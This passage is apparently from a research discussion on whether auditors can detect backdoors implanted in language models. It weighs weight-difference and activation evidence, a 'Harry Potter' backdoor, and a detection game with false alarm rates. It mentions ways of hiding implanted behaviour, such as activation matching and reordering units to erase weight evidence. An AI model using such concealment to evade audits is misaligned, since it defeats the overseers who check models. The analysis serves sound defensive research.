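An implanted behavior is useful to the trainer only if it still works after being hidden, and every attempt to hide it may create new evidence. An auditor can combine several tests, look for signs of tampering, and retest stored weights later. The best evidence that auditors have the advantage is that weight differences still revealed the backdoors after the word penalty, and that matching activations across all layers badly weakened the Harry Potter backdoor. In Stamm's game, an analyst can do well even against a forger who knows the detectors and responds optimally, provided the analyst can accept enough false alarms.

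The evidence from weights came from models whose trainers had prepared only for tests of outputs and activations, and reordering the units removed most of that evidence. The evidence on activation matching comes from a single backdoor, whose trigger may have made it unusually hard to hide.

The 15% false alarm rate in Stamm's game is also a serious obstacle to screening many models, because an auditor would wrongly flag about 150 of every thousand clean ones. When backdoors are rare, such flags are a poor basis for an accusation, though they could still help an investigator who has a good second test for the flagged models.
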